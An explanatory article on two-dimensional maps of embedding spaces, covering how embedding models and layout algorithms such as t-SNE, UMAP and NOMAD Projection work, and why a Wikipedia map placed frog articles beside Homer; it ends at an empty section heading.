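# Two-dimensional maps of embedding spaces as a way to inspect embedding models

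## What is a map of an embedding space?

A map of an embedding space is a two-dimensional scatter plot in which each point represents one document, and documents that a neural network treats as similar should lie close together. The network, called an embedding model, turns each document into a list of several hundred numbers. A second program, the layout algorithm, then assigns each list a position on the plane. People make these maps to get an overview of collections too large to read, such as all of Wikipedia, and to inspect the embedding model. A surprising neighbour on the map may result from something odd in the numbers, but it may also have another cause, and most of the difficulty in reading the maps is telling which.

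### From text to numbers

The list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as a position in a space with one dimension per entry. The common multilingual models compared in *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (Nussbaum and Duderstadt, 2025) have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. A single entry usually has no readable meaning. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* explains that the coordinates refer only to each other, unlike latitude and longitude, which refer to real places on Earth. The information is in the relative positions, such as "dog" being nearer to "cat" than to "chair".

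Contrastive training produces these distances. Its raw material is pairs of texts that somebody has reason to think belong together, such as a title and the article under it, or a sentence and its translation. At each step the model turns a batch of pairs into vectors, and the training program adjusts the model so that each text lands closer to its own partner than to the partners of the others. Nussbaum and Duderstadt trained their model, Nomic Embed v2, on 1.6 billion pairs in batches of 16,384, so each text had one right partner and 16,383 wrong ones. For a text q_i with partner d_i, the quantity that training tries to make small is

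$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q_i,d_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(q_i,d_j)/\tau}}$$

where s is the similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over the whole batch, and τ is a constant, 0.02 in this case. The fraction is the right partner's share of the total. Suppose all 16,383 wrong texts trail the right one by 0.1 in similarity. The share is then about 0.009, and the model has a lot left to learn. If they trail by 0.3, the share is 0.995 and there is almost nothing to gain. Only the gaps matter here: add the same amount to every similarity and the fraction stays as it was. So a similarity of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, and two models can put quite different numbers on the same pair of texts.

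A further round of training usually follows, using "hard negatives", which are wrong texts that closely resemble the right one. Nussbaum and Duderstadt used ten for each query. This recipe was still in use in 2026, when *Giga-Embeddings* described the same broad contrastive stage, followed by a stage with hard negatives and then one that mixes several tasks.

The choice of training pairs determines what closeness means in an embedding space. In *M3-Embedding*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained BGE-M3, the model later used to map Wikipedia in all its languages, on 1.2 billion pairs in 194 languages. These included titles with article bodies, titles with abstracts, and translated sentences, so closeness in BGE-M3 means something like "about the same thing, in whatever language". *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) applies the same kind of loss to pairs of texts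 by one author, so closeness there means shared authorship. Pairs can also teach a model things its developers didn't intend. The description of a Romanian model family, *Neurograf v1* (2026), notes that many of its positive pairs share much of their wording. A model may be able to match such pairs by their shared words without learning what the texts are about.

### Cosine similarity, with three sentences

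The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction, so vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

*Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the widely used software library Sentence Transformers, compares three sentences: "The weather is lovely today.", "It's so sunny outside!" and "He drove to the stadium." The two weather sentences have a similarity score of 0.6660, though they share no words. The stadium sentence scores 0.1046 with the first and 0.1411 with the second.

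These three documents can be drawn on a sheet of paper with their distances intact. When each vector is scaled to length 1 and the cosines are converted to straight-line distances, the documents form a triangle with sides of about 0.82, 1.31 and 1.34. A fourth document can make an exact drawing impossible. Four documents that are all equally unlike one another form a pyramid, and its edges can't all be equal in a flat drawing. A map of a million documents has to distort distances almost everywhere.

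The scores also reflect degrees of relatedness, which matters for maps. In Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart*, a newer model compares the question of which planet people call the Red Planet with three statements. One about the reddish soil of Mars scores 0.6115, one about the size of Jupiter 0.4360, and one about photosynthesis 0.1893. The Jupiter statement does not answer the question, but it scores well above the photosynthesis statement because it is about planets.

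### Four steps from documents to picture

*Atlas Whitepaper* divides map-making into vectorisation, layout optimisation, annotation and presentation. Duderstadt, Mulyar and colleagues wrote it at Nomic AI, the company behind the mapping service Nomic Atlas. *Mapping the Terrain*, byemarianne's notes on a lecture by Brandon Duderstadt, the company's founder, gives the same steps plainer names: embed, project, annotate and render.

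Duderstadt (2025) carried out the first two steps for every article in every language edition of Wikipedia and published the vectors in *Wikivecs*. He cut each article to its first 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a long article's place on the map depends only on its opening. Nomic Embed v2 then turned each shortened article into 768 numbers, which took several days on a high-end graphics processor and filled about a terabyte. Finally, a layout algorithm called NOMAD Projection gave each article two coordinates by pulling each point towards its nearest neighbours in the original space and pushing it away from the rest. The two-dimensional version is small enough to analyse on a laptop.

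Annotation adds colours, clusters and labels, and tools differ in whether they group the original vectors or the points on the map. The Atlas whitepaper describes clustering the original vectors and having a language model write a short topic label for each cluster. WizMap (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) divides the finished map into nested squares and labels each square with its most distinctive keywords. Labels from either method can mislead. A WizMap label, for example, describes whatever documents the layout placed together, even if they are unrelated.

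Rendering turns the coordinates into pixels. This sounds trivial, but for years it set the limit on how many documents a map could hold.

### The tools, and what they let a reader do

*Embedding Projector* (2016) describes a tool of the same name from Google. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues had interviewed engineers and researchers at the company about what they wanted from embeddings. Many wanted to check a point's nearest neighbours, as a step towards trusting the model. Others wanted to see large clusters or the overall shape, or to find directions in the space that carry a meaning. The paper's main example uses 35,000 phrases from emails.

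Seven years later, Wang and colleagues used WizMap to show 63,000 abstracts of papers on language processing, and then 3.6 million vectors of image prompts and generated images, in a web browser. Nomic Atlas dates from the same year, and its makers used it to display 11 million points from Obelics, a collection of web pages for training models on text and images. *EMBEDDING ATLAS* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's tool of the same name, which drew 4 million points on a laptop chip at 60 frames a second. *NOMAD Projection* (Duderstadt, Nussbaum and van der Maaten, 2025) presents the largest map so far in this line, made from BGE-M3 vectors of multilingual Wikipedia. It has 60 million points and took about 5.8 hours to make on eight graphics processors. The previous largest map covered PubMed, the database of biomedical papers.

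Recent work has tried to shorten the wait for a map. WizMap and Embedding Atlas can't show a map until its layout is finished. In *GPUMAP*, Jung and Jo (2026) rebuilt UMAP, a popular layout algorithm, so that a partial map appears early and improves as more points arrive. On a dataset of 5 million points, the first partial map appeared after 8.4 seconds, compared with 50.4 seconds for the first map from standard UMAP.

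At these sizes a printed plot is nearly useless. If 60 million articles were spread evenly over the 1,600-by-1,600-pixel window used in Embedding Atlas's speed test, each pixel would represent about 23 of them. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Nomic AI's NOMAD Projection uses Enterprise Datasets to Visually Map Multilingual Wikipedia* describes the whole Wikipedia map as a dense ball with sparse clusters scattered beside it. Duderstadt, Nussbaum and van der Maaten zoomed in by a factor of 20 to reach Greek mythology, by another 20 to reach Homer, and by another 5 to read single titles. At that total magnification of 2,000, a print 20 centimetres wide would have to be 400 metres wide to show the same detail.

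A reader can also search for a word to see where it appears on the map. When the Nomic team searched the Obelics map for "race", it highlighted several separate regions, including politics and Formula 1. Hovering over or clicking a dot shows its text, which is important because the dot itself has no content and a label is only a summary. In the Embedding Projector, clicking a point also lists its nearest neighbours with their distances and highlights them on the map. If the list comes from the original vectors and the highlighted points are scattered, the layout has separated points that are close together in the embedding space. Embedding Atlas adds filters, so a reader can restrict a map of 196,630 wine reviews to three countries or a range of scores and see which parts remain.

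### A map of a map

In her lecture notes, byemarianne calls a two-dimensional map of an embedding space "a map of a map". The embedding model makes the first map by turning each document into a vector, which is a position in several hundred dimensions. The layout algorithm then makes a flat map from the vectors alone, without using the documents.

When two articles lie side by side, the model may have given them similar vectors for a poor reason, or the layout may have put dissimilar vectors next to each other. Duderstadt lists the second problem among the limitations of his dataset, noting that a finding from the two-dimensional positions may not hold for the 768-dimensional vectors.

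### Where a pattern can come from

The Embedding Atlas paper describes an invented but realistic scene in which an analyst colours wine reviews by country, sees clusters by region, and guesses that wines from one region taste alike. She may be right, but the cause of such a pattern could lie in at least four places: the corpus, the surface of the text, the model and the projection.

A pattern on the map may simply reflect what is in the corpus, the collection of documents being mapped. Most of the wines in the dataset are American, so American reviews will fill much of the map whatever the model does. Duderstadt used such patterns to look for gaps in Wikipedia's coverage. He overlaid English and Russian Wikipedia in two colours and searched for regions with only one. In a purely Russian region about Russian scientists, nine of the ten articles he checked had no English counterpart. A purely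 English cluster on biblical manuscripts looked like a similar gap, but six of the ten articles he checked there do exist in Russian. Their Russian versions had landed elsewhere on the map, so missing articles cannot fully explain that cluster.

The surface of a text is its wording, language, length and template, as opposed to its subject. Wine reviewers may name the grape or the valley, and each country's wines may have gone to a different reviewer with favourite phrases. Either could group the reviews by country even if the wines tasted identical. Such a grouping is a text artefact, a pattern that is present in the original vectors but comes from wording or format. In one cluster of the Obelics map, the Nomic team found several documents containing the same leftover placeholder, a string that an earlier processing step should have replaced. Sentence pairs in the Sentence Transformers documentation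 may show the same effect. "The dog plays in the garden" has a similarity score of 0.2838 with a sentence about a cat sitting outside and 0.2277 with one about a man playing guitar. The shared verb may explain why the second score is so close to the first, but two scores are not enough to tell.

Some patterns in a map reflect a relation between two kinds of content that the model has learned and another model might not have. Such a relation is a learned association if it holds in the original vectors and remains after controlling for wording and format. byemarianne relays an example from a map of AI-generated pictures, where images of Elon Musk lay near images of Donald Trump and Jeff Bezos, and all of them lay near images of money. Faces do not look like banknotes, but the vectors came from CLIP, a model trained on images together with their captions, and captions do connect these men with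 wealth. She argues that the cluster would vanish with a purely visual model. Mapping the same pictures with such a model could test this.

Finally, the projection can create patterns that are absent from the original vectors, called projection artefacts. Duderstadt's lecture describes one, the "moon effect", in which clusters far from the main mass change position between runs of the layout, like moons in orbit. If the French reviews sat beside the Italian ones after one run and across the map from them after another, with the vectors unchanged, an analyst could learn nothing about wine from their position.

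Checking those vectors can expose a projection artefact, but it cannot separate the other three causes, because all three affect the vectors. These causes can also combine. On the Wikipedia map, frog species appeared beside Homer. Duderstadt, Nussbaum and van der Maaten suspect the frogs' Greek-derived names are the reason, which would make both the wording and BGE-M3's response to it responsible.

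## How does an algorithm place millions of documents on a plane?

A simple way to flatten a cloud of points is to turn it until it looks widest and draw its shadow. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with vectors by finding the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. A document's positions along these two directions become its map coordinates. PCA suits some data well. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of layout methods, applied it to gene activity in 23,800 mouse brain cells, and the first two directions held 49.1% of the variance, the usual measure of spread.

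Text is harder for PCA. The same review mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each a vector of 768 numbers, and the result was a fuzzy cloud. The first two directions held only 6.6% of the variation. Any two directions would hold 0.26% if the variation were spread evenly, so PCA did find some structure. But two paragraphs that differ only along the other 766 directions land on the same spot.

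Multidimensional scaling, which moves the points around until the distances on the map match the original distances as well as possible, did even worse because distances in a space of many dimensions tend to be nearly equal. For example, about 95% of pairs of vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in 768 dimensions are between 1.36 and 1.46 apart. Distances between embeddings of real text vary more, but de Bodt and colleagues found the distances between their paragraphs too similar to reproduce in two dimensions.

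Two other algorithms, t-SNE and UMAP, gave readable maps of the same paragraphs, with clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. They do this without preserving most distances accurately. Both try to keep each document close to its nearest neighbours in the original space, regardless of how far away those neighbours were.

### Springs on a nearest-neighbour graph

Both algorithms start from a nearest-neighbour graph, a network that links each document to the k documents whose vectors are closest to its own. Each link acts like a spring that pulls two points together on the map, while every point also pushes every other point away. The program gives the points starting positions, then moves each one a little in the direction of the total force on it, repeating the move several hundred times until the layout settles.

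Without the push, all the points would collapse onto one spot. The push is the same for every pair at a given distance, regardless of what the documents are about. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, call it remarkable that a force that doesn't depend on the data influences the picture so much. Everything the layout reflects about the documents comes from the links and the starting positions.

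Sixty million documents form 1.8 million billion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so most programs find the links by searching for approximate neighbours. UMAP usually uses NN-descent, which Jung and Jo explain by the idea that a neighbour of a neighbour is likely to be a neighbour. Each document starts with a random list of neighbours. The program then compares pairs of documents that have a neighbour in common, adds any closer matches to their lists, and repeats the process. This avoids nearly all of the comparisons, but it misses some true neighbours. The map then has no spring between those pairs, and a reader can't tell from the finished map which springs are missing.

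### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, or t-SNE, in 2008. It converts the distances between embeddings into link strengths, does the same for the distances between points on the map, and moves the points to make the two sets of strengths match as closely as possible.

For a document i with vector x_i, the strength of its link to document j is

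$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The bandwidth σ_i sets how quickly link strength falls with distance. Before the division, the strength is 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. Dividing by the denominator then makes the strengths of each document's links add up to 1.

Every document has its own bandwidth, and the user controls all of them through a single setting, the perplexity. It is defined as

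$$2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j\neq i} p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

where H_i is the entropy of document i's link strengths. A document with 30 equally strong links and no others has a perplexity of exactly 30, so the number works as an effective count of neighbours. Most programs use 30 by default and search for the σ_i that produces it. In a crowded part of the space the bandwidth comes out small, and in an empty part large. An article with dozens of near-duplicates and an article with only remote relatives therefore both end up with about 30 effective neighbours, and the map loses most of the difference between them.

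*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) points out that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE layout. The constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that turns distances into neighbor probabilities by the same factor, which cancels. Some of the distortions on finished maps follow from this property. The contrastive loss used to train embedding models is also unchanged when the same constant is added to every similarity.

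Next, t-SNE averages the two directions of each link and divides by the number of documents n:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

These strengths add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. Each document has at least half of the average share of that total, because its own outgoing links always count. Even an article that is on no other document's list of neighbours is therefore pulled towards its own neighbours.

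On the map, where document i has position y_i, similarity takes a different form:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{Z},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2},\qquad Z=\sum_{k\neq l}w_{kl}$$

The function w has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly. At a map distance of 3, w is still 0.1, whereas the bell-shaped curve exp(−d²) has dropped to about 0.0001. That curve already falls to 0.1 at a distance of 1.5. The heavy tail therefore lets moderately similar documents sit twice as far apart, which relieves the crowding caused by squeezing hundreds of dimensions into two.

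The quantity that t-SNE makes small is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of strengths:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

It penalises the two possible mistakes differently. If two close neighbours end up far apart, so that q is a hundred times smaller than p, the pair adds 4.6 times p to the total. If two unrelated documents end up side by side, their p is close to zero, so the pair itself adds almost nothing. This mistake is penalised indirectly, because all the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for an unrelated pair leaves less for real neighbours.

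Leaving out a constant, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log w_{ij}\;+\;\log\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}$$

The first part shrinks when linked documents move closer, and this is the pull. The second shrinks when points in general move apart, and this is the push. Böhm and colleagues write out the resulting forces, and up to a constant the force on document i is

$$\sum_j n\,p_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,(y_j-y_i)\;-\;\frac{n}{Z}\sum_j w_{ij}^2\,(y_j-y_i)$$

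For a link of given strength, the pull is proportional to d/(1+d²), where d is the distance on the map. This is 0.5 at a distance of 1 and about 0.1 at a distance of 10, so unlike an ordinary spring, a link pulls less as it stretches beyond a distance of 1. The push is proportional to d/(1+d²)², which is 0.25 at a distance of 1 and about 0.001 at a distance of 10. A single distant point therefore has almost no effect, but there may be millions of them, and their combined push can matter.

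The pull between two neighbours is weak when they are far apart on the map, so a pair that starts on opposite sides may never come together. The layout settles into a stable arrangement that it can reach from its starting positions, and different starting positions can lead to different maps. To counter this, programs often take the starting positions from PCA, which makes a poor map but gets some of the broad arrangement right. They also multiply the pull by 12 for the first 250 steps, called early exaggeration, so that similar documents can gather before the push spreads them out.

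The exact choice of bandwidths apparently doesn't matter much. Böhm and colleagues replaced the graded strengths with yes-or-no links between each item and its 15 nearest neighbours, and the map of MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, hardly changed. The layout seems to depend mainly on which items are linked, and much less on how similar the linked items are.

### UMAP

UMAP, which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced in 2018, uses the same kind of springs with somewhat different formulas. For a document j among i's nearest neighbours, 15 of them by default, the link strength is

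$$v_{j|i}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where d_ij is the original distance and ρ_i is normally the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour thus always has a strength of 1, even if it is an unrelated article that merely happens to be the least distant one. UMAP then combines the two directions by adding them and subtracting their product, which keeps the result, v_ij, between 0 and 1. On the map it uses a slightly adjusted version of t-SNE's w. The stated loss compares the two for each pair. Apart from a part that doesn't depend on the map, it is

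$$-\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\Big)$$

The first term pulls linked documents together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. Because neither term contains Z, the program can work on one pair at a time without keeping a running total over the whole map.

UMAP maps have tighter clusters and more white space than t-SNE maps of the same data. On the Simple English Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries within the topic of world countries. Böhm and colleagues reproduced most of this difference by multiplying the pull between points in t-SNE by a constant for the whole run. At a factor of about 4, the digit map closely resembled UMAP's. The ten clusters shrank, and similar-looking digits formed two groups, one of 4, 7 and 9 and one of 3, 5 and 8. At a factor of 30,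 all the clusters joined up. For most of their other datasets, factors between 4 and 15 gave the best match to UMAP.

UMAP behaves like t-SNE with a stronger attraction between points. This comes from a shortcut in how the program computes the repulsion, not from UMAP's stated loss function.

### Cutting the cost of the push

The pull takes little computation because each document has only a few dozen springs. The push acts between all pairs of documents, so a map of 60 million documents has 1.8 quadrillion forces at every step.

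Barnes-Hut t-SNE reduces the work from n² to roughly n log n by sorting the points into a tree of regions and treating each distant region as a single point. A later version, FIt-SNE, spreads the points over a grid and computes the repulsive forces there with a fast Fourier transform. Both methods approximate the forces but still include every document's contribution.

Negative sampling saves more computation but also loses more information. Each time UMAP pulls a document, it picks a few others at random, five by default, and only those push the document away. With 15 links per document, 60 million documents need 4.5 billion pushes per round, or one for every 400,000 pairs of documents.

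Böhm and colleagues found that the sampling systematically weakens the push, rather than just making the forces noisier. The full loss contains about n/k pushes for every pull, and the program applies only m of them, so the effective strength is about km/n of the stated one. For the 70,000 digits, with k = 15 and m = 5, that is roughly a thousandth. They checked this on a sample of 6,000 digits. Increasing m made the map grow and the white space between clusters shrink, as a stronger push should, but the map didn't change when they also weakened the push per draw in proportion. They then wrote a version of UMAP that follows the stated loss in full, with no sampling, and the push overwhelmed everything else. They call the compact clusters that people like in UMAP maps "a serendipitous consequence" of the sampling.

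*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion by another route. In t-SNE, the total Z changes as the map grows and typically ends between 50 and 100 times n. Negative sampling in effect replaces Z with a fixed value of n(n−1)/2m, and a larger Z means a weaker push. For 70,000 items, the fixed value is 70 to 140 times t-SNE's Z. For 60 million, it would be at least 60,000 times as large, if t-SNE's usual range still held. This suggests that UMAP and t-SNE maps should differ more as collections grow. But the experiments behind the formula used only tens of thousands of items, so how much the two would differ on a map of Wikipedia is an open question.

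Random draws also make the layout depend on their order. *ibUMAP* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a push between points computed on a grid, as FIt-SNE does, and moves all the points at once instead of one at a time. Its layouts varied less from run to run, and on ordinary processors it ran a median of 3.3 times faster than standard UMAP, but it did slightly worse on most measures of map faithfulness.

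### InfoNC-t-SNE

Sampling need not distort the balance of forces so badly. Damrich and colleagues describe a method, InfoNC-t-SNE, that samples and still approximates t-SNE. It turns layout into a guessing game. The program takes a document i, one of its true neighbours j, and m documents drawn at random. It then scores how easily one could pick out the true neighbour from the positions on the map alone:

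$$-\log\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+\sum_{r=1}^{m}w_{ir}}$$

Suppose the true neighbour sits at a distance of 1 and five random documents sit at a distance of 10. The neighbour has w = 0.5 and the others have about 0.01 each, so the fraction is 0.91 and the loss is 0.09. If one of the random documents moves to a distance of 1, the fraction falls to 0.48 and the loss rises to 0.73. To lower the loss, the program pulls the true neighbour closer and pushes that random document away.

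This is nearly the formula used to train an embedding model, as Damrich and colleagues stress. The main differences are that the right partner comes from the nearest-neighbour graph, and that the program moves the points directly instead of adjusting a neural network. Making a map of Wikipedia this way therefore involves two similar steps, the first in 1,024 dimensions and the second in two. The second step treats the neighbours found in the first as correct.

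The number of random documents, m, controls how close the method comes to t-SNE. On the digits, maps made with m = 5 looked different from a t-SNE map, while m = 500 came much closer but took far more computation. Using few draws loses information at short range because the draws rarely include a document's neighbors on the map. If an unrelated article sits right beside Homer on a map of 60 million documents, the chance that five random draws include it is one in 12 million. Most of the push on any document therefore comes from distant documents, and very little comes from unrelated ones nearby.

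### NOMAD Projection

At the size of Wikipedia, memory also becomes a problem. *Explainable & Accessible AI*, a set of slides on NOMAD Projection, puts 25 million vectors of 768 numbers at 76 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a high-end graphics processor (GPU), has 80 gigabytes of memory. The 60 million vectors behind the Wikipedia map need about three times that, so they have to be spread over several processors. A spring between two documents on different processors would then require the processors to exchange data at every step, which can easily take longer than the calculation.

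Duderstadt and colleagues designed NOMAD Projection to avoid most of it. The name stands for Negative Or Mean Affinity Discrimination. It works as follows.

The partition step uses an algorithm called k-means to divide the original vectors into cells. K-means places a set of centres, assigns each document to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each whole cell then goes to one GPU.

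The program finds each document's exact nearest neighbours within its cell by comparing it only with the other documents there. This restriction is meant to keep linked documents, which attract each other, on the same processor. If an article's closest match lies just across a cell border, the graph omits that link and connects the article to a less similar document in its own cell instead.

**Weights.** NOMAD ignores how far away the neighbours are and uses only their rank. The neighbour with rank r, among k, gets the weight

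$$p_r=\frac{e^{1/r}}{\sum_{s=1}^{k}e^{1/s}}$$

With k = 64, the numerator is e¹ = 2.718 for the nearest neighbour and e^(1/64) = 1.016 for the 64th, so the nearest pulls only about 2.7 times as hard at the same distance on the map. Most of that difference is gone after the first few ranks. The nearest neighbour gets 3.9% of the total weight, the second 2.4%, the tenth 1.6% and the last 1.5%. These percentages are the same for every document, so a near-copy of an article and a barely related page each get 3.9% if they are the nearest neighbour in the cell. This may not do much harm to the look of a map, since the graded strengths mattered little on the digits, but the weights no longer show whether a link joins closely matched or barely related documents.

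**Starting positions.** These come from PCA.

**Push.** NOMAD uses the guessing game of InfoNC-t-SNE with one change. For some cells it draws random documents as usual. The others, such as those on other processors, it represents by their average position on the map. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_i\sum_j p(j|i)\,\log\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+A_i+B_i},\qquad A_i=m\sum_{c}s_c\,w(y_i,\mu_c)$$

Here p(j|i) is the rank weight of neighbour j, and B_i is the sum of w over the documents drawn in the ordinary way. A_i covers the cells that the program replaces with their averages, where s_c is the share of all documents in cell c and μ_c is the cell's average position. A cell with 2% of the documents counts as 2% of the random draws, all placed at μ_c. The processors exchange only these averages, once per pass through the data.

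Replacing a cell's documents with their average position works well if the cell is compact and distant, but poorly if it is spread out. Suppose half of a cell's documents are at a distance of 2 from Homer and the other half are at a distance of 18 in the same direction. Their average position is at a distance of 10, where w is 0.01. The true mean of w is 0.10, almost all of it from the nearby half, so the program underestimates the cell's contribution tenfold.

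Duderstadt and colleagues prove that their loss is approximately an upper bound on that of InfoNC-t-SNE, so reducing their loss should also reduce InfoNC-t-SNE's. Part of the proof is exact, but the step that replaces a cell with its average is an approximation that is reliable only where the cells are small compared with their distance from the document.

The partition probably has the larger effect on how one should read the map. No spring connects two cells, so nothing pulls related cells towards each other. Their arrangement comes from the PCA start and from the push, which does not depend on subject matter. The large-scale layout therefore relies heavily on the same projection that turned the Simple English Wikipedia into a fuzzy cloud. Two groups of articles from different cells may well end up side by side without any link having pulled them together. In tests by Duderstadt and colleagues,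 maps made with more GPUs kept local neighbourhoods better but the large-scale order slightly worse. They attributed the worse large-scale order to the missing springs between cells.

Overlapping cells would fix some of this. NVIDIA's *Run Massive-Scale UMAP in Minutes Using Multiple GPUs* describes a version of UMAP that also divides the vectors into clusters but assigns each vector to more than one, typically the two nearest. It finds neighbours within each cluster and merges the results into one graph, so links can cross the borders. Placing each vector in two clusters doubles the memory and adds computation. The graph is still approximate. NVIDIA's documentation page *All-neighbors* notes that even an exhaustive search within the clusters is not exact, because each vector is compared only with others in its assigned clusters.

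### How long it takes

The earlier map of PubMed covered 21 million abstracts. Its makers used OpenTSNE, which runs FIt-SNE on ordinary processors, and a machine with half a terabyte of memory. Duderstadt and colleagues laid out the same vectors again with NOMAD and kept about as much of each document's neighbourhood as the earlier map had. The table lists their times beside NVIDIA's for UMAP.

| Vectors | Method | Hardware | Time |
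|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, 21 million | OpenTSNE | 16 CPUs | 8 hours |
| PubMed, 21 million | NOMAD Projection | 8 H100 GPUs | 1.47 hours |
| Multilingual Wikipedia, 60 million | NOMAD Projection | 8 H100 GPUs | about 5.8 hours |
| 59 million, 768 dimensions | NVIDIA's UMAP | 1 GPU | 9.6 minutes |
| MIRACL dataset, 106 million, 2,048 dimensions | NVIDIA's UMAP | 8 H100 GPUs | 8 minutes |

On PubMed, NOMAD was 5.4 times faster than OpenTSNE. But NOMAD ran on eight of the most powerful GPUs on the market at the time and OpenTSNE on 16 CPUs, so it is hard to say how much of the speedup comes from the method rather than the hardware.

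Duderstadt and colleagues also tried NVIDIA's UMAP on PubMed with one H100, but it ran out of memory, evidently because of their set-up rather than UMAP itself. According to NVIDIA, version 24.10 of its software keeps the vectors in the computer's main memory and fetches them in pieces, which let a single GPU handle 59 million of them. In *Massive-Scale Out-Of-Core UMAP on the GPU*, Park, Nolet and colleagues (2026) measured a 22.7-fold speedup over CPUs on smaller datasets. Their figure of up to 74-fold for the largest datasets is a projection, because UMAP on CPUs never finished at that size, even with two terabytes of memory.

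UMAP took eight minutes and NOMAD nearly six hours, but this comparison doesn't settle which method gives the better map for the time, because the two teams used different data and scored their maps with different measures. NVIDIA's multi-GPU version of UMAP spreads only the search for neighbours over several processors, while NOMAD also spreads the layout.

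## Why did a map of Wikipedia put frogs next to Homer?

The Wikipedia map made with NOMAD Projection has a small patch where articles about frogs lie beside articles about Homer. Duderstadt and colleagues described this patch in 2025, when they tested whether the map made sense at every level of zoom, and Duderstadt has used it in talks since. The example combines an observation on the map, a measurement in the original vectors and a guess about the cause.

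They zoomed in from the whole map to the region on Greek mythology and then to the part about Homer, where they labelled four clusters. "Homer" and "The Iliad & Odyssey" were unsurprising, but the other two were "Dutch Frog Taxonomy" and "Hungarian Frog Taxonomy".

The magnification at that point is 400, so the patch covers about 1/160,000 of the map's area. At average density it would hold only 375 of the 60 million articles. The real patch may be more crowded, but the frogs are very close to Homer for a map of this size.

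When Duderstadt and colleagues zoomed in on the Homer cluster and plotted 25 random titles, nearly all of them referred to Homer, in various languages. Frogs also had their own clusters. So the layout had not simply scrambled this part of the map, but that doesn't explain why it put the frog clusters next to Homer.

### The check in the original vectors

The map alone could not show whether BGE-M3, the embedding model behind it, had helped put the frogs near Homer. Duderstadt and colleagues therefore compared Homer's original vector with those of the Iliad and a frog genus from the Dutch cluster. Homer's vector was more similar to the frog's than to the Iliad's.

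The text gives only this order, without similarity values or the name of the measure, so readers can't tell whether the frog came out ahead narrowly or by a wide margin.

The frog was *Hamptophryne*, which they spell "Hamptophyrne". According to the American Museum of Natural History's online catalogue of the world's amphibians, the genus has two species and lives along the northern and western sides of the Amazon basin, in countries such as Venezuela, Peru and Bolivia. Its English name is "bleating frogs".

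*Hamptophryne* has no connection to Greece except its name, the second half of which comes from *phryne*, a Greek word for toad. Some similarity to Homer would be reasonable for an article about a frog from the Peloponnese, because the article would mention Greece, but that explanation doesn't apply here.

### The explanation from Greek names

Duderstadt and colleagues conjecture that BGE-M3 makes a "category error". Many scientific names of animals come from Greek, and the researchers suspect that the model treats an article that merely contains a Greek-looking name, like the one on frogs, as similar to an article about something Greek, like the one on Homer.

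BGE-M3 splits text into tokens, and it probably splits a rare name like *Hamptophryne* into several fragments. Some of these fragments may be common in Greek names and rare elsewhere. If most of the training texts that contained them were about ancient Greece, the model could have learned to place any text containing them closer to that subject. The effect would probably be small in a long article, but it could be large in a short one that consists mostly of scientific names.

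The idea is plausible, but Duderstadt and colleagues did not test it, and it leaves a lot unexplained. The biggest difficulty is that the Iliad is at least as Greek as any frog article. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all vectors have length 1 and one direction in the space represents "Greek". Homer and the Iliad each have a component of 0.5 along it, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to their cosine similarity. Their other shared subjects, such as epic poetry and the Trojan War, add 0.20, for a total of 0.45.

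If the frog article has only the Greek direction in common with Homer, it needs a component of 0.9 to reach the same total. The squares of a vector's components add up to 1, and 0.9 squared is 0.81, which leaves only 0.19 for everything else in the article, including its being about a frog. Greek spelling could explain why Homer is closer to *Hamptophryne* than to an animal with a Latin name. But for the frog to be closer to Homer than the Iliad is, the spelling would have to dominate the frog's vector almost completely, or something else would have to move the Iliad away from Homer.

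The conjecture also doesn't explain why the neighbours are frogs, since beetles, mosses and dinosaurs have Greek-derived names too. The name *Hamptophryne* is the same in every edition of Wikipedia, so its spelling alone doesn't explain why the two clusters were Dutch and Hungarian. Spelling may still be one cause among several, and separating its effect from those of language and article format would take experiments that change one of them at a time.

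### The Battle of Frogs and Mice

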